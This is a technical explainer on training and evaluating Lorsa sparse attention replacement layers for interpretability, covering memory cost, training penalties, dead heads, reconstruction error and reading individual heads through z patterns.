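During training, memory is a tighter constraint than computation. For each sequence of $n$ tokens, OpenMOSS's software stores an $n \times n$ attention pattern for every QK group. The documentation's example uses batches of 16 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. For a Llama layer with 256 groups, the patterns for one such batch contain 17 billion numbers, or 69 GB at four bytes each. An A100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 40 or 80 GB of memory. With 32 groups, the patterns would need less than 9 GB, so reducing the number of groups saves much more memory on patterns than on parameters.

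The parameters themselves need less space. Wang and colleagues trained their Lorsa layers with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter. For the Llama layer, the parameters, their gradients and these averages take up 8.6 GB in total. Without shared QK circuits, they would take up about 550 GB.

Halving the length of each text also halves the memory needed for the patterns, if the number of tokens per batch stays the same. He and colleagues trained on texts of 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama, and Wang and colleagues later used 2,048 for Llama. But Llama-3.1-8B can process around 128,000 tokens, so none of these layers was trained to retrieve information from far back in a long document. Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, could help because they compute attention in small blocks and never store the full patterns. Such a kernel should work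 for Lorsa, because a group of 128 Lorsa heads has the same shape as an original Llama head up to the selection step.

### Training data and time

An SAE can train on single tokens shuffled together from many texts. A Lorsa layer needs whole sequences, because each activation depends on the earlier tokens. In OpenMOSS's example, a batch of 32,768 tokens therefore comes from only 16 texts, which makes it less varied than a shuffled batch of the same size.

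The training data also takes up a lot of space. He et al. trained each model on 800 million tokens, which they found was enough for convergence. Training Lorsa requires the original attention layer's input and output at every token. For one Llama layer, that is 8,192 numbers per token, or about 13 TB in total at two bytes per number. The alternative to storing this data is to run Llama during training and discard the activations after use.

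Processing 800 million tokens with the full Llama model takes roughly $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, counting two per parameter per token. Training one Lorsa layer on 1,024-token texts takes about $2.9 \times 10^{18}$, counting six per parameter per token and adding an eighth for attention. Training several layers from a single run of Llama therefore takes much less compute than running it again for each layer.

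At 40% of an A100's peak speed, training one sparse attention layer for Llama would take 6 to 13 hours, depending on the numerical precision and excluding the time to run Llama itself. Actual training is probably slower, since a machine-written summary of the ICLR paper by He and colleagues lists about 24 A100-hours per layer for Llama and 2 for Pythia. At those rates, a full set of layers would take about 770 GPU-hours for Llama and 24 for Pythia.

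## Training the layer and avoiding heads that never activate

Training adjusts the weights of the replacement layer until its output matches the original layer's. Many different sets of heads could match it about equally well, so the method also has to favour heads that a person can understand. OpenMOSS and Anthropic did this in different ways.

### Two training objectives

Lorsa is trained only to minimise the squared error $\lVert \hat{y}_i - y_i \rVert^2$, averaged over all tokens, where $y_i$ is the original layer's output at token $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is Lorsa's. This objective has no term that encourages simple heads, so any simplicity comes from the architecture, in which every head has a rank-one OV circuit and only $K$ heads contribute at each token.

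Anthropic's attention replacement layer is also a wide attention layer that learns to reproduce the original output, but its heads can have any rank up to their width and no top-K rule limits how many are active. Jermyn and colleagues instead added a penalty on the weights of each head. With $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty, the objective is

$$\text{squared error} \;+\; \lambda \sum_h \Big( \lVert W_{QK}^h \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV}^h \rVert_* \Big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1 .$$

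The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $W$, which are the factors by which $W$ stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix that copies four perpendicular directions at strength 1 and maps the rest to zero has a nuclear norm of 4. Penalising the nuclear norm tends to push small singular values to zero, which lowers the rank.

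Computing singular values for every head at every training step is expensive. Jermyn and colleagues avoid it by penalising the two factors of each matrix instead. For the QK circuit, the relevant fact is

$$\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert_* \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert W_Q \rVert^2 + \lVert W_K \rVert^2 \right),$$

where $\lVert W \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The two sides are equal when the factors are balanced. With single numbers in place of matrices, 6 can be 2 × 3, which gives (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 on the right, or √6 × √6, which gives exactly 6. Training can rebalance the factors without changing their product, so minimising the cheap expression also minimises the nuclear norm.

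### What the simplicity penalty favours

A skip-trigram is a rule such as promoting "mind" after "keep" and "in". It needs only one direction in each circuit. Suppose a model has four such rules with nothing in common, all of strength 1, and let $\beta = 0.75$. A single head that implements all four has a nuclear norm of 4 in both circuits, while each of four separate heads would have a norm of 1 in both.

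Induction is different because its parts are not independent. If an induction circuit can match any of four previous tokens and copy any of four following tokens, all 16 combinations have to work. Splitting the circuit by output direction gives four heads with one OV direction each, but every head still needs all four QK directions.

| Circuit | Penalty as one head | Penalty as four heads |
|---|---|---|
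| Four independent skip-trigrams | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 4 × (1 × 1)^0.75 = 4 |
| Induction with rank 4 in QK and in OV | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 4 × (4 × 1)^0.75 ≈ 11.3 |

The penalty therefore separates the skip-trigrams and keeps the induction circuit together. The same calculation gives the limits on $\beta$. For $n$ skip-trigrams, the penalty is $n^{2\beta}$ with one head and $n$ with separate heads, so separating them lowers the penalty only if $\beta$ is above 1/2. For an induction circuit with rank $N$ in QK and $M$ in OV, the penalty is $(NM)^\beta$ with one head and $M N^\beta$ with the split version, so a single head has the lower penalty only if $\beta$ is below 1. Jermyn and colleagues add the condition that the induction head's two circuits work in mostly separate parts of the residual stream.

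Each Lorsa head writes to only one direction, so Lorsa has to make the split that this penalty avoids. The four induction heads can share a QK circuit, but a reader still has to interpret all four. For skip-trigrams, Lorsa gives the OV circuit the right rank, but its objective doesn't simplify the QK circuit. Which design fits better depends on how many output dimensions real attention units have.

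The penalty depends on the size of the weights as well as their rank, and a head needs large QK weights to attend sharply to one token. Doubling all of a head's attention scores multiplies its penalty by 2^0.75, or about 1.7. The penalty may therefore favour heads that spread their attention, which are usually harder to interpret. In some variants, Jermyn and colleagues also penalised attention patterns that were not sparse.

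### Why Anthropic stopped

The attention replacement layer partly worked. Jermyn and colleagues found heads that implemented specific skip-trigrams and others that appeared to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and after spending a fair amount of time on this, they concluded that poorly optimised training was the most likely cause.

They found this hard to fix. The layer had many interacting parts, differed from the models they were used to training, and was hard to run efficiently with many heads. They could also choose between several loss functions, each with its own settings, but had no clear measure for deciding, for example, whether a penalty that gives a smaller error produces a better layer than one that gives simpler heads. They still thought the approach could probably work, though not easily, and moved on to simpler experiments that each addressed one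 part of the problem.

Lorsa avoids some of these choices. Once a researcher has fixed the number of heads and $K$, they can compare training runs by reconstruction error alone, which makes tuning much easier. The run with the lower error better meets the layer's training objective, but its heads aren't necessarily more interpretable, because the objective doesn't measure interpretability.

### The training recipe

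He and colleagues took their training text from SlimPajama, a public collection of English web pages, code, scientific papers and other documents. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) give the fullest list of training settings, for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, later retitled *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*.

Wang and colleagues train on 800 million tokens in batches of 32,768, which takes about 24,400 steps. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, rises from zero to 0.0002 over the first 500 steps, stays there, and falls to 1% of that value over the last fifth of training. They chose 0.0002 after trying eight values between 0.00001 and 0.0004. For SAEs on the output of the same layer, they chose 0.00004, perhaps because their SAE batches were an eighth of the size.

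Someone who has trained SAEs can easily get the batch size wrong, because OpenMOSS's software counts whole texts in the batch size for Lorsa. With texts of 2,048 tokens, a setting of 4,096, which is normal for an SAE, would put 8.4 million tokens in every batch. The context length in the layer's settings also has to match the length of the stored activations.

The software can also vary $K$ during training, with settings for the initial $K$ and the number of steps over which it moves to its final value. Starting with a larger $K$ lets more heads contribute early on, so more of them have a chance to learn. The example lists 1,500 warm-up steps, but its initial and final values are both 256, so $K$ never changes.

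The software's default settings for the position encoding may not match the original model's. The base, for example, sets how slowly the slowest pairs of coordinates rotate. It defaults to 10,000, but the example for Qwen3-1.7B uses 1,000,000. With heads of width 128, the slowest pair completes one turn in about 54,000 tokens at the default base and about five million at the larger one. Llama 3.1 needs further settings because its designers altered the rotation speeds to handle longer texts.

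### Starting from the original QK circuits

Because a Lorsa QK circuit has the same shape as an original one, its weights can start as copies of the original weights instead of random values. He and colleagues compared three options, measuring error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the original output.

| QK circuits | FVU |
|---|---|
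| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original layer, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original layer and frozen | 12.4% |

Copying the weights made almost no difference to the final error if training could then change them. The gap was 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs. OpenMOSS still strongly recommends copying, because the layer then starts from a good approximation of the original computation. That could make training faster or more reliable.

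Freezing the copied weights raised the error by about a tenth. He and colleagues infer that the trained QK circuits capture information that the original ones lack. This inference supports their argument that Lorsa does more than split the original OV circuits while leaving the attention patterns unchanged.

At least part of the gap may have another explanation. A standard Lorsa layer for Pythia has 96 QK circuits and the original layer has 12, so copying the original circuits would produce eight identical copies of each. Unless training can change the copies, the layer has only 12 distinct attention patterns, the minimum that He and colleagues recommend even for trained circuits. A fairer comparison would give the trained layer only 12 circuits too.

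The frozen layer explained 87.6% of the variance using only the original attention patterns, so new patterns account for a small part of what Lorsa reproduces.

### Why heads die

He and colleagues reported that most heads in their Lorsa layers were inactive, even after a search for better training settings. Attention-output SAEs had the same problem. Wang and colleagues call an SAE feature dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens, and the same definition works for a Lorsa head. A dead head takes up memory and computation, though it does not make the output wrong.

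The top-K rule makes it hard for a dead head to recover. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. If a head is outside the top $K$, its output is zero, and small changes to its vectors $w_v$ and $w_o$ have no effect on the error. Training therefore doesn't change these vectors, and the head stays outside the top $K$ unless something else changes. In Lorsa, the head shares its QK circuit with other heads, and training the active heads in the group often changes that circuit. This also changes the dead head's attention pattern, which may raise its activation.

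The Adam optimiser can make the problem of inactive features worse. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages based on past gradients (the derivatives of the error with respect to the weight). Wang and colleagues explain that these averages become outdated while a feature is inactive, so its next activation can trigger a disproportionately large update that makes it inactive again. With their settings, the first update after a very long inactive period would be about three times the learning rate, whereas a typical update is no larger than the learning rate. SparseAdam, a variant of Adam, avoids this by changing a feature's weights and averages only when the feature is active.

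Other remedies give inactive features a training signal. Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains a selection of dead features to predict the live features' reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues list AuxK among their settings for Lorsa, with 512 dead heads at a time and a loss weight of 1/32.

Jermyn and colleagues used a different method for their multitoken transcoders, which keep only a limited number of features in each text. The limit is high enough that it matters only early in training. After that, a feature is inactive only when its activation before the ReLU is negative. They added a small penalty on negative values, which pushes inactive features back up towards zero. The penalty has to be very small because it applies on nearly every token. For a feature that should be active on one token in 1,000, the penalty balances the ordinary sparsity penalty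 when it is about a thousandth as strong. This method would not be enough in a Lorsa layer, where a head with a small positive activation is still outside the top $K$.

### Attention outputs fill only part of the space

These remedies treat the problem during training. Wang and colleagues looked for its cause in the attention outputs themselves. They collected outputs from 10 million tokens, subtracted the average and computed the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the resulting table, which measure how much the outputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli defined in 2007, summarises these values in one number:

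$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big( -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} .$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If the values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is about 2.6, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

Attention outputs in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B have effective ranks between 2,351 and 2,654, or 57% to 65% of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. The residual stream after the same layers has an effective rank close to 90% of its dimensions. About 60% of the directions account for 99% of the variance in attention outputs, compared with over 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

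Wang and colleagues also tested how much the smaller directions matter to the model. They replaced a layer's output with its projection onto the largest directions and compared the harm to the model's predictions with the harm from removing the output. Attention outputs needed 39% of their directions to recover 99% of the loss, while MLP outputs needed 95% of theirs.

The low rank comes mostly from the output matrix $W_O$, which shrinks some directions far more than others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this reflects overlap between heads that write to the same directions, as attention superposition would predict. But heads with unrelated functions could also write to the same directions.

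The pattern holds across several model families, with exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the residual stream has a lower effective rank (990) than the attention output (1,122).

### Low rank and dead features

SAEs on attention outputs do have far more dead features than SAEs on the residual stream. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Llama at different values of $K$ and counted the dead ones:

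| SAE trained on | Effective rank | Dead at $K = 32$ | Dead at $K = 64$ | Dead at $K = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

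Effective rank cannot be the only factor. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, but at $K = 32$ the layer 15 SAE has 46% dead features and the layer 23 SAE has 0.3%. A larger $K$ also reduces dead features in nearly every case, which makes sense because more features can then be active at each token.

Low rank may lead to dead features because features start out pointing in random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 19% of its squared length in the 768 directions along which the outputs vary most. The rest lies in directions where the outputs vary little. This doesn't explain why some of these features recover and others die, and Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism remains unclear.

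### Active subspace initialisation

Wang and colleagues' remedy, active subspace initialisation, starts every feature in the part of the space that the outputs use. For an SAE, they find the 768 directions along which the attention outputs vary most, and project the decoder's random starting vectors onto the space these directions span. They then set the encoder to the decoder's transpose. Any number of directions from 256 to 2,048 worked well. Random subspaces gave worse results than ordinary initialisation, so the benefit comes from choosing the right directions.

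In an SAE with 32,768 features and $K = 50$, on the attention output of layer 15, the method cut the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. Although this revived about half of the features, it reduced the normalised error by only 5%, from 0.334 to 0.317. In a blinded rating, features from SAEs with and without the method were about equally easy to interpret.

The number of dead features is also a poor guide to reconstruction quality, because AuxK can keep features alive without making them useful. At layer 7, AuxK left only 98 dead features and active subspace initialisation left 5,308, but the SAE with active subspace initialisation had the lower error (0.289 compared with 0.298).

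The largest reduction in dead features, from 87% to under 1%, was in SAEs with about a million features and required SparseAdam as well as active subspace initialisation. At that size, the initialisation alone left more dead features than AuxK did.

Active subspace initialisation works much less well if $K$ starts high and then falls. Wang and colleagues found that it failed for top-K SAEs trained this way. In a related kind of SAE, they saw the features drift out of the active subspace while many were active at once. They suggest training in the active subspace until the SAE reaches its target sparsity, and only then continuing in the full space. They ran these tests on SAEs, but the results are also a reason to keep $K$ constant when training Lorsa with this method, as the example in OpenMOSS's documentation does.

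### Results for Lorsa

A Lorsa head needs a different procedure, because it reads from the layer's input and writes to its output. Wang and colleagues divide the Lorsa heads equally among the original heads, which gives 1,024 for each of the 32 heads in a Llama layer. For each original head, they find the 128 main directions that it reads from the residual stream, and they choose each Lorsa head's $w_v$ at random within the space that these directions span. They then pass this vector through the original head's own OV circuit:

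$$w_o = W_{OV}\, w_v ,$$

and rescale both vectors to length one. Since an original Llama head can read at most 128 directions, this covers everything it can read. Each Lorsa head starts as a rank-one piece of an original head, writing what that head would write if it received $w_v$.

Matching these two vectors probably matters as much as choosing the right subspace. If $w_v$ and $w_o$ are unrelated, a head activates on one direction and writes another, which usually adds to the error. Training then lowers the head's activation until it falls out of the top $K$. Gao and colleagues found that initializing an SAE with matching encoder and decoder weights was important for preventing dead features.

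Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with the sizes that He and colleagues had used and otherwise identical settings. The proportion of dead heads fell significantly and the reconstruction improved, but they show the size of the effect only in a plot. The drop from 87% to under 1% comes from much larger SAEs trained with a different optimiser, so it does not apply to these Lorsa layers, which were trained with ordinary Adam. The test covers only one layer, and it cannot separate the effect of the subspace from that of the match between $w_v$ and $w_o$, because the procedure changes both.

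OpenMOSS now recommends this initialisation together with copied QK weights. Its example for Qwen3-1.7B has 16 QK groups, one for each original head, so each group can start with that head's attention pattern and 4,096 rank-one pieces of what the head copies. Wang and colleagues had started their QK circuits from random weights, so their result does not depend on copying the original attention patterns.

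## Measuring how closely it matches the original layer

The standard measure of how well a trained Lorsa layer matches the original is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Write $y_i$ for the original layer's output at token $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for Lorsa's output, and $\bar{y}$ for the average of the original outputs over all tokens. Then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2} .$$

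A perfect copy has an FVU of 0%. A layer that writes the average output at every token has an FVU of 100%, and a layer can do worse than that. Suppose the outputs have only two dimensions and the text has four tokens:

| Token | Original output | Lorsa output | Squared error | Squared distance from the average (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 1) | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | 1 | 4 |
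| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1.5) | 0.25 | 4 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 4 |

The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances to 16, so the FVU is 12.5%. Half of the squared error comes from the second token, but the total doesn't show this. Squaring also makes the errors look small, since a typical error vector here is about 35% as long as the original output's typical distance from its average.

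The denominator matters when comparing results. Dividing by the squared lengths of the outputs, without subtracting the average, would give 2/24, or 8.3%. A few tokens with very large outputs can also dominate both sums. Wang and colleagues train their layers without the special tokens that open, close and pad each text, and an evaluation that includes these tokens could give a quite different number.

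### Results by layer

He et al. measured the FVU of Lorsa in every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the FVU of SAEs trained on the outputs of the same layers. Lorsa's FVU is generally higher, and the two follow a similar trend from layer to layer. The paper plots these results as curves and gives exact values, between 11.2% and 12.4%, only for a test of different starting weights for the QK circuits.

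These values are probably too optimistic for Llama. Wang and colleagues' SAEs on Llama's attention outputs have normalised errors of 20% to 36%, depending on the layer, the training method and $K$. Those SAEs keep at most 80 features per token, while Lorsa keeps 128 heads, so the errors are not directly comparable. But if Lorsa usually does worse than an SAE on the same layer, an FVU of 11% would be surprisingly good for a middle layer of Llama.

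Reconstruction error may also make heads harder to interpret. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Lorsa layers and transcoders for Leela Chess Zero, which reads a chess position as 64 tokens, one for each square. They used 800 million tokens from rated Lichess games and gave each Lorsa layer as many heads as a transcoder had features. Some heads and features remained difficult to interpret, and the researchers list reconstruction error as one possible cause.

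### How the error depends on size and K

He and colleagues also trained top-K SAEs of different sizes for comparison in their scaling study on layer 3 of Pythia-160M. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their own SAEs in which the loss at a given $K$ falls as the SAE gets more features, but never below a floor that depends only on $K$. Lorsa's loss follows a similar relation. If it also has such a floor, adding heads cannot fully make up for a $K$ that is too small.

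Lorsa's loss is higher than the SAE's, which He and colleagues consider reasonable because the SAE has an easier task. The SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to compute it from the residual stream. To write "Potter" at the second "Harry", a Lorsa head has to find the first "Potter", give it the right attention weight and read the right value from it. A mistake in any of these steps adds to the error.

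Comparing Lorsa and an SAE at the same number of parameters also favours the SAE. An SAE feature needs two vectors, one to read and one to write, while a Lorsa head, including its share of a QK circuit, uses as many parameters as four vectors. A standard Lorsa layer for Pythia has 6,144 heads and 18.9 million parameters, which would be enough for an SAE with 12,288 features.

The standard Lorsa layer could nevertheless copy the original exactly if it had no limit on active heads. Pythia's 12 heads have 768 value dimensions in total. Because Lorsa's ReLU removes negative activations, each dimension would need two Lorsa heads, one for positive values and one for negative. That makes 1,536 heads in 24 QK groups, well within the 6,144 heads and 96 groups available. But up to 768 of these heads would be active at every token, and the limit is 64. The error therefore comes from this limit and from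 imperfect training.

Some of the error comes from training, since active subspace initialisation lowers it without changing the layer's size or $K$. So part of the gap He and colleagues measured was probably avoidable.

### Errors that Lorsa and SAEs share

He and colleagues also found that Lorsa and SAEs tend to fail in the same places. Both have difficulty with the same layers, and in layers 2, 6 and 10 of Pythia-160M, the lengths of their error vectors rise and fall together across 64 tokens. He and colleagues then compared the directions of the errors on about 10,000 tokens in those three layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and found a correlation they call nontrivial.

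The match in error lengths is weak evidence of a common cause. Both methods use a fixed number of directions at every token, so both should make larger errors where the original layer produces a large or complicated output. Dividing each error by the length of the original output at that token would remove part of this effect.

The match in direction is more informative, but the two errors would be somewhat similar even if the methods failed for unrelated reasons. Each error is a missing part of the same output, so both point partly towards that output. A well-fitted reconstruction is roughly perpendicular to its error, so at an FVU of 11% the error has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with the original output (measured from its average). If the two errors were otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity would be about 0.33 × 0.33, or 0.11. The cosine similarity of two random directions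 in Pythia's 768-dimensional residual stream is typically only about 0.04 away from zero. A similarity of 0.1 between the errors would therefore look significant next to random directions, but only a much higher value, such as 0.5, would be evidence of a shared cause.

He and colleagues borrow the term "dark matter" for the part that sparse methods leave unexplained, and suggest several reasons why Lorsa and SAEs might share it:

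- **Very rare features.** A direction that the model uses once in ten million tokens hardly affects the training loss, so neither method learns it. More heads and more training data should then reduce the error.
- **Dense structure.** The original layer may write small amounts along hundreds of directions at every token. With 64 active heads, Lorsa could not reproduce this however many heads it had in total.
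- **Nonlinear structure.** Some information may not take the form of separate directions with a strength for each. Both methods assume this form.

All three could be true at once. The last two would be limits of sparse dictionaries in general, which represent an output as a sum of a few learned directions.

Research on SAEs gives some evidence that rare features are not the whole explanation. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2025) split an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of its input can predict and a nonlinear remainder. They found that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part, and that new SAEs trained on it do worse. It also harms the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Choosing the active features more carefully for each input reduced it only very slightly. If Lorsa's error has a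 similar part, adding heads will leave much of it in place. Applying this separation to Lorsa would require some care, because its input and target are different vectors.

### The effect on the model's predictions

The FVU weights errors in all output directions equally, but some directions matter more to the rest of the model than others. A small error in a direction that later layers rely on can change the prediction, while a larger error elsewhere may have no effect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes reconstruction, which the FVU measures, from replacement, which is how closely the whole model behaves like the original once the new layers are in place. Measures of replacement include how often the most likely next token stays the same and the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved.

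A simpler measure is the increase in the next-token loss when a reconstruction takes the place of the layer's real output. Wang and colleagues measured this for their SAEs on attention outputs. Three SAEs with almost the same normalised error, about 0.30, raised the loss by different amounts:

| Layer | Normalised error | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.300 | 0.0072 |
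| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 0.298 | 0.0046 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 0.301 | 0.0013 |

The largest increase is more than five times the smallest, but all three are small in absolute terms. An increase of 0.0072 lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 0.7% on average. But removing one attention layer often does little harm to a model, so the increase should be compared with the loss added by removing the layer's output. If removal added 0.2, that increase would mean the SAE preserves 96% of what the layer contributes, compared with 64% if removal added only 0.02.

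Wang and colleagues plot this measurement for Lorsa at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 heads and several values of $K$. In their plot, better starting directions reduce both the increase in loss and the reconstruction error. The paper by He and colleagues gives no next-token loss for its layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the page for the Qwen3-1.7B release, gives none either, although that release replaces both the attention and the MLP layers.

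### Replacing many layers

Results for one layer do not show what happens when Lorsa replaces every attention layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the errors add up. Twelve errors of length 1 have a combined length of about 3.5 if their directions are perpendicular, and 12 if they all point the same way. Later layers also receive inputs that contain errors from earlier ones. The original attention layers may respond differently to these inputs, and Lorsa layers trained on the original model's activations were not trained on inputs with such errors.

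Transcoders have the same problem. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a transcoder whose features can write to several layers. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time, even though it kept the original attention layers.

A lower FVU doesn't always lead to a better account of a prediction, either. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder by their replacement score, which is roughly the share of the influence on a prediction that passes through features instead of unexplained error. The transcoder with the worst FVU had the second-best replacement score. It had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for two of the others, so there were more features for influence to pass through. This makes scores like this hard to compare between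 Lorsa layers with different values of $K$.

### The same output by a different route

Lorsa could match the original layer's output perfectly on ordinary text and still compute it differently. Suppose the original layer predicts "Potter" by induction, using the fact that "Harry" came before an earlier "Potter". A Lorsa head could write the same output by matching "Harry" directly with any earlier "Potter", regardless of what came before it. The two methods give the same answer in most texts about Harry Potter, but only induction works on repeated random tokens, so comparing the layers on such tokens would distinguish the two methods.

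The training objective doesn't reward the replacement layer for computing its outputs in the same way as the original. In the QK initialisation test, the layers that could change their attention patterns had a lower FVU than the layer that had to keep the original patterns. Anthropic's attention replacement layer has the same weakness, because it also learns by matching outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* sets a stricter standard, that a change to the replacement model should have the same effect as the same change to the original. For example, a researcher could remove the first "Potter" from the input of both attention layers and check whether their outputs change in the same way.

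### Signs of a bad fit

An SAE trained on the same attention output with the same $K$ is a useful comparison for Lorsa. If the SAE also does badly, the output is probably hard to describe with so few directions. If only Lorsa does badly, the problem is more likely to be in how it computes its attention patterns. Of the causes in the table below, He and colleagues tested the two limits on the QK circuits, and Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the starting directions. The other causes follow from how the layer works and are places to start looking.

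| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| High FVU even after the loss stops falling | QK circuits narrower than an original head, or fewer QK groups than original heads |
| FVU near or above 100% | Wrong input or target, such as the residual stream before normalisation |
| Lorsa much worse than the SAE in one layer | Position settings that differ from the original model's, or too few distinct attention patterns |
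| Lorsa and the SAE both poor on the same tokens | $K$ too small, or structure that a few directions cannot capture |
| Error that grows towards the end of long texts | Training on shorter texts, or wrong position settings |
| Very large errors at the first token | Training that left out the special opening token |
| Most heads dead | Random starting directions, many of them outside the space that attention outputs use |
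| Low FVU but a large increase in next-token loss | Errors in small directions that later layers depend on |

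## Interpreting a single head

Reconstruction error measures how closely a Lorsa layer reproduces the original output, but not what each head does. To find that out, He and colleagues look at the text on which a head is most active, trace its activations back to earlier tokens, and compare its weights with SAE features.

### The strongest activations

He et al. run each layer over 100 million tokens of text held out from training and, for each head, keep the 16 tokens where its activation $z$ is largest. Reading these tokens in context usually gives a first guess about what the head does.

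An average head in a Pythia layer is active on about a million of the 100 million tokens, so a description that fits the 16 strongest cases may not fit the rest. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) examined this problem for SAE features, with explanations written by a language model. Explanations based on the strongest examples were more concise and specific, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Testing only on strong examples would have hidden this, so the researchers drew their test examples evenly from ten bands of activation strength. A person reading a Lorsa head can do the same.

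A zero at a token can also mislead, because it may only mean that the head fell outside the top $K$, not that it had no activation before the selection. If a head is unexpectedly inactive at a token that fits its description, its activation before the top-$K$ selection is worth checking.

### The z pattern

The z pattern splits an activation exactly into one contribution $c_{ij}$ per token:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = A_{ij}\, v_j = A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j) .$$

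(This formula leaves out the learned constant, which would only add a fixed multiple of the attention weights.) In the earlier example, heads 1 and 2 share their attention weights, but their z patterns look quite different:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attention weights | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Values of head 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | |
| z pattern of head 1 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
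| Values of head 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| z pattern of head 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both heads place 70% of their attention on the second token, but that token supplies 91% of head 1's activation and none of head 2's. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would wrongly conclude that both heads fetch information from the second token.

The attention map and the z pattern differ most when a head attends mainly to a token that contributes almost nothing to its activation. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the opening token, where its value is 0.1, and 10% to a name, where its value is 20. The contributions are 0.09 and 2. The attention map suggests that the head mainly uses the opening token, but the z pattern shows that nearly all of its activation comes from the name. A token with a negative value lowers the activation.

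For SAEs trained on attention outputs, researchers use a similar breakdown called direct feature attribution. It combines the attention patterns of all the original heads, so a z pattern makes it much easier to investigate why the head attended where it did. Neuronpedia's pages for the Qwen3-1.7B layers show z patterns when a reader hovers over a head's top tokens (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

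### What the head reads and writes

The z pattern shows which tokens matter, but not which of their properties the head reads. The vector at "Potter" may encode that the token is a surname, that the previous token was "Harry" and that the text is fiction. To separate such properties, He and colleagues train one SAE on the Lorsa layer's input and another on its output.

Suppose the input SAE represents token $j$ as a sum of features with strengths $f_a$ and decoder directions $d_a$. Apart from the SAE's error and constant terms, the head's value at that token is

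$$v_j = \sum_a f_a\,(w_v \cdot d_a) .$$

Each input feature contributes to the value in proportion to its strength and to how well its decoder direction $d_a$ aligns with $w_v$. He and colleagues therefore rank input features by the cosine similarity between $d_a$ and $w_v$. For output features, they compare $w_o$ with the encoder directions of the output SAE, because the encoder determines how strongly a feature responds to what the head writes.

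These similarities depend only on the weights. A feature may be very similar to $w_v$ but never occur at the tokens the head attends to, and a feature with a lower similarity may supply most of the value because it activates very strongly. The top features are therefore candidates to check against the tokens in the z patterns.

Multiplying the output direction $w_o$ by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits shows which tokens the head directly promotes or suppresses, a technique known as the logit lens. Neuronpedia lists these tokens for a head in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, labelled *say "replace"*. The head most strongly promotes 替换, Chinese for "replace", with a score of 60.5, followed by "replacement" at 58.75 and "replace" at 55.5. "Substitute" is also in the top ten. The tokens it suppresses most, such as "Derrick" and ".gc", have nothing obvious in common, and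 their scores are about a quarter as large.

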